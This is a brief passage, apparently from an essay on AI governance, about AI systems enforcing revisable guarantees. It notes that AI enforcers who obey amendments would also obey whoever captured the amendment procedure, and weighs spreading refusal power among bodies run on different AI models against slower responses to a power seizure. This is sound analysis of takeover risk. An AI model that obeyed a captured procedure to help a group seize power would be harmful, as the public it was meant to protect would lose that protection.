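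A revisable guarantee still needs an enforcer. Its AI enforcers would have to obey properly made amendments, so they would also obey anyone who captured the amendment procedure. Spreading enforcement among several bodies that can each refuse would make capture harder, provided they do not all run on the same AI model. It would also slow their response to a group about to seize power, when they might have only weeks to act.
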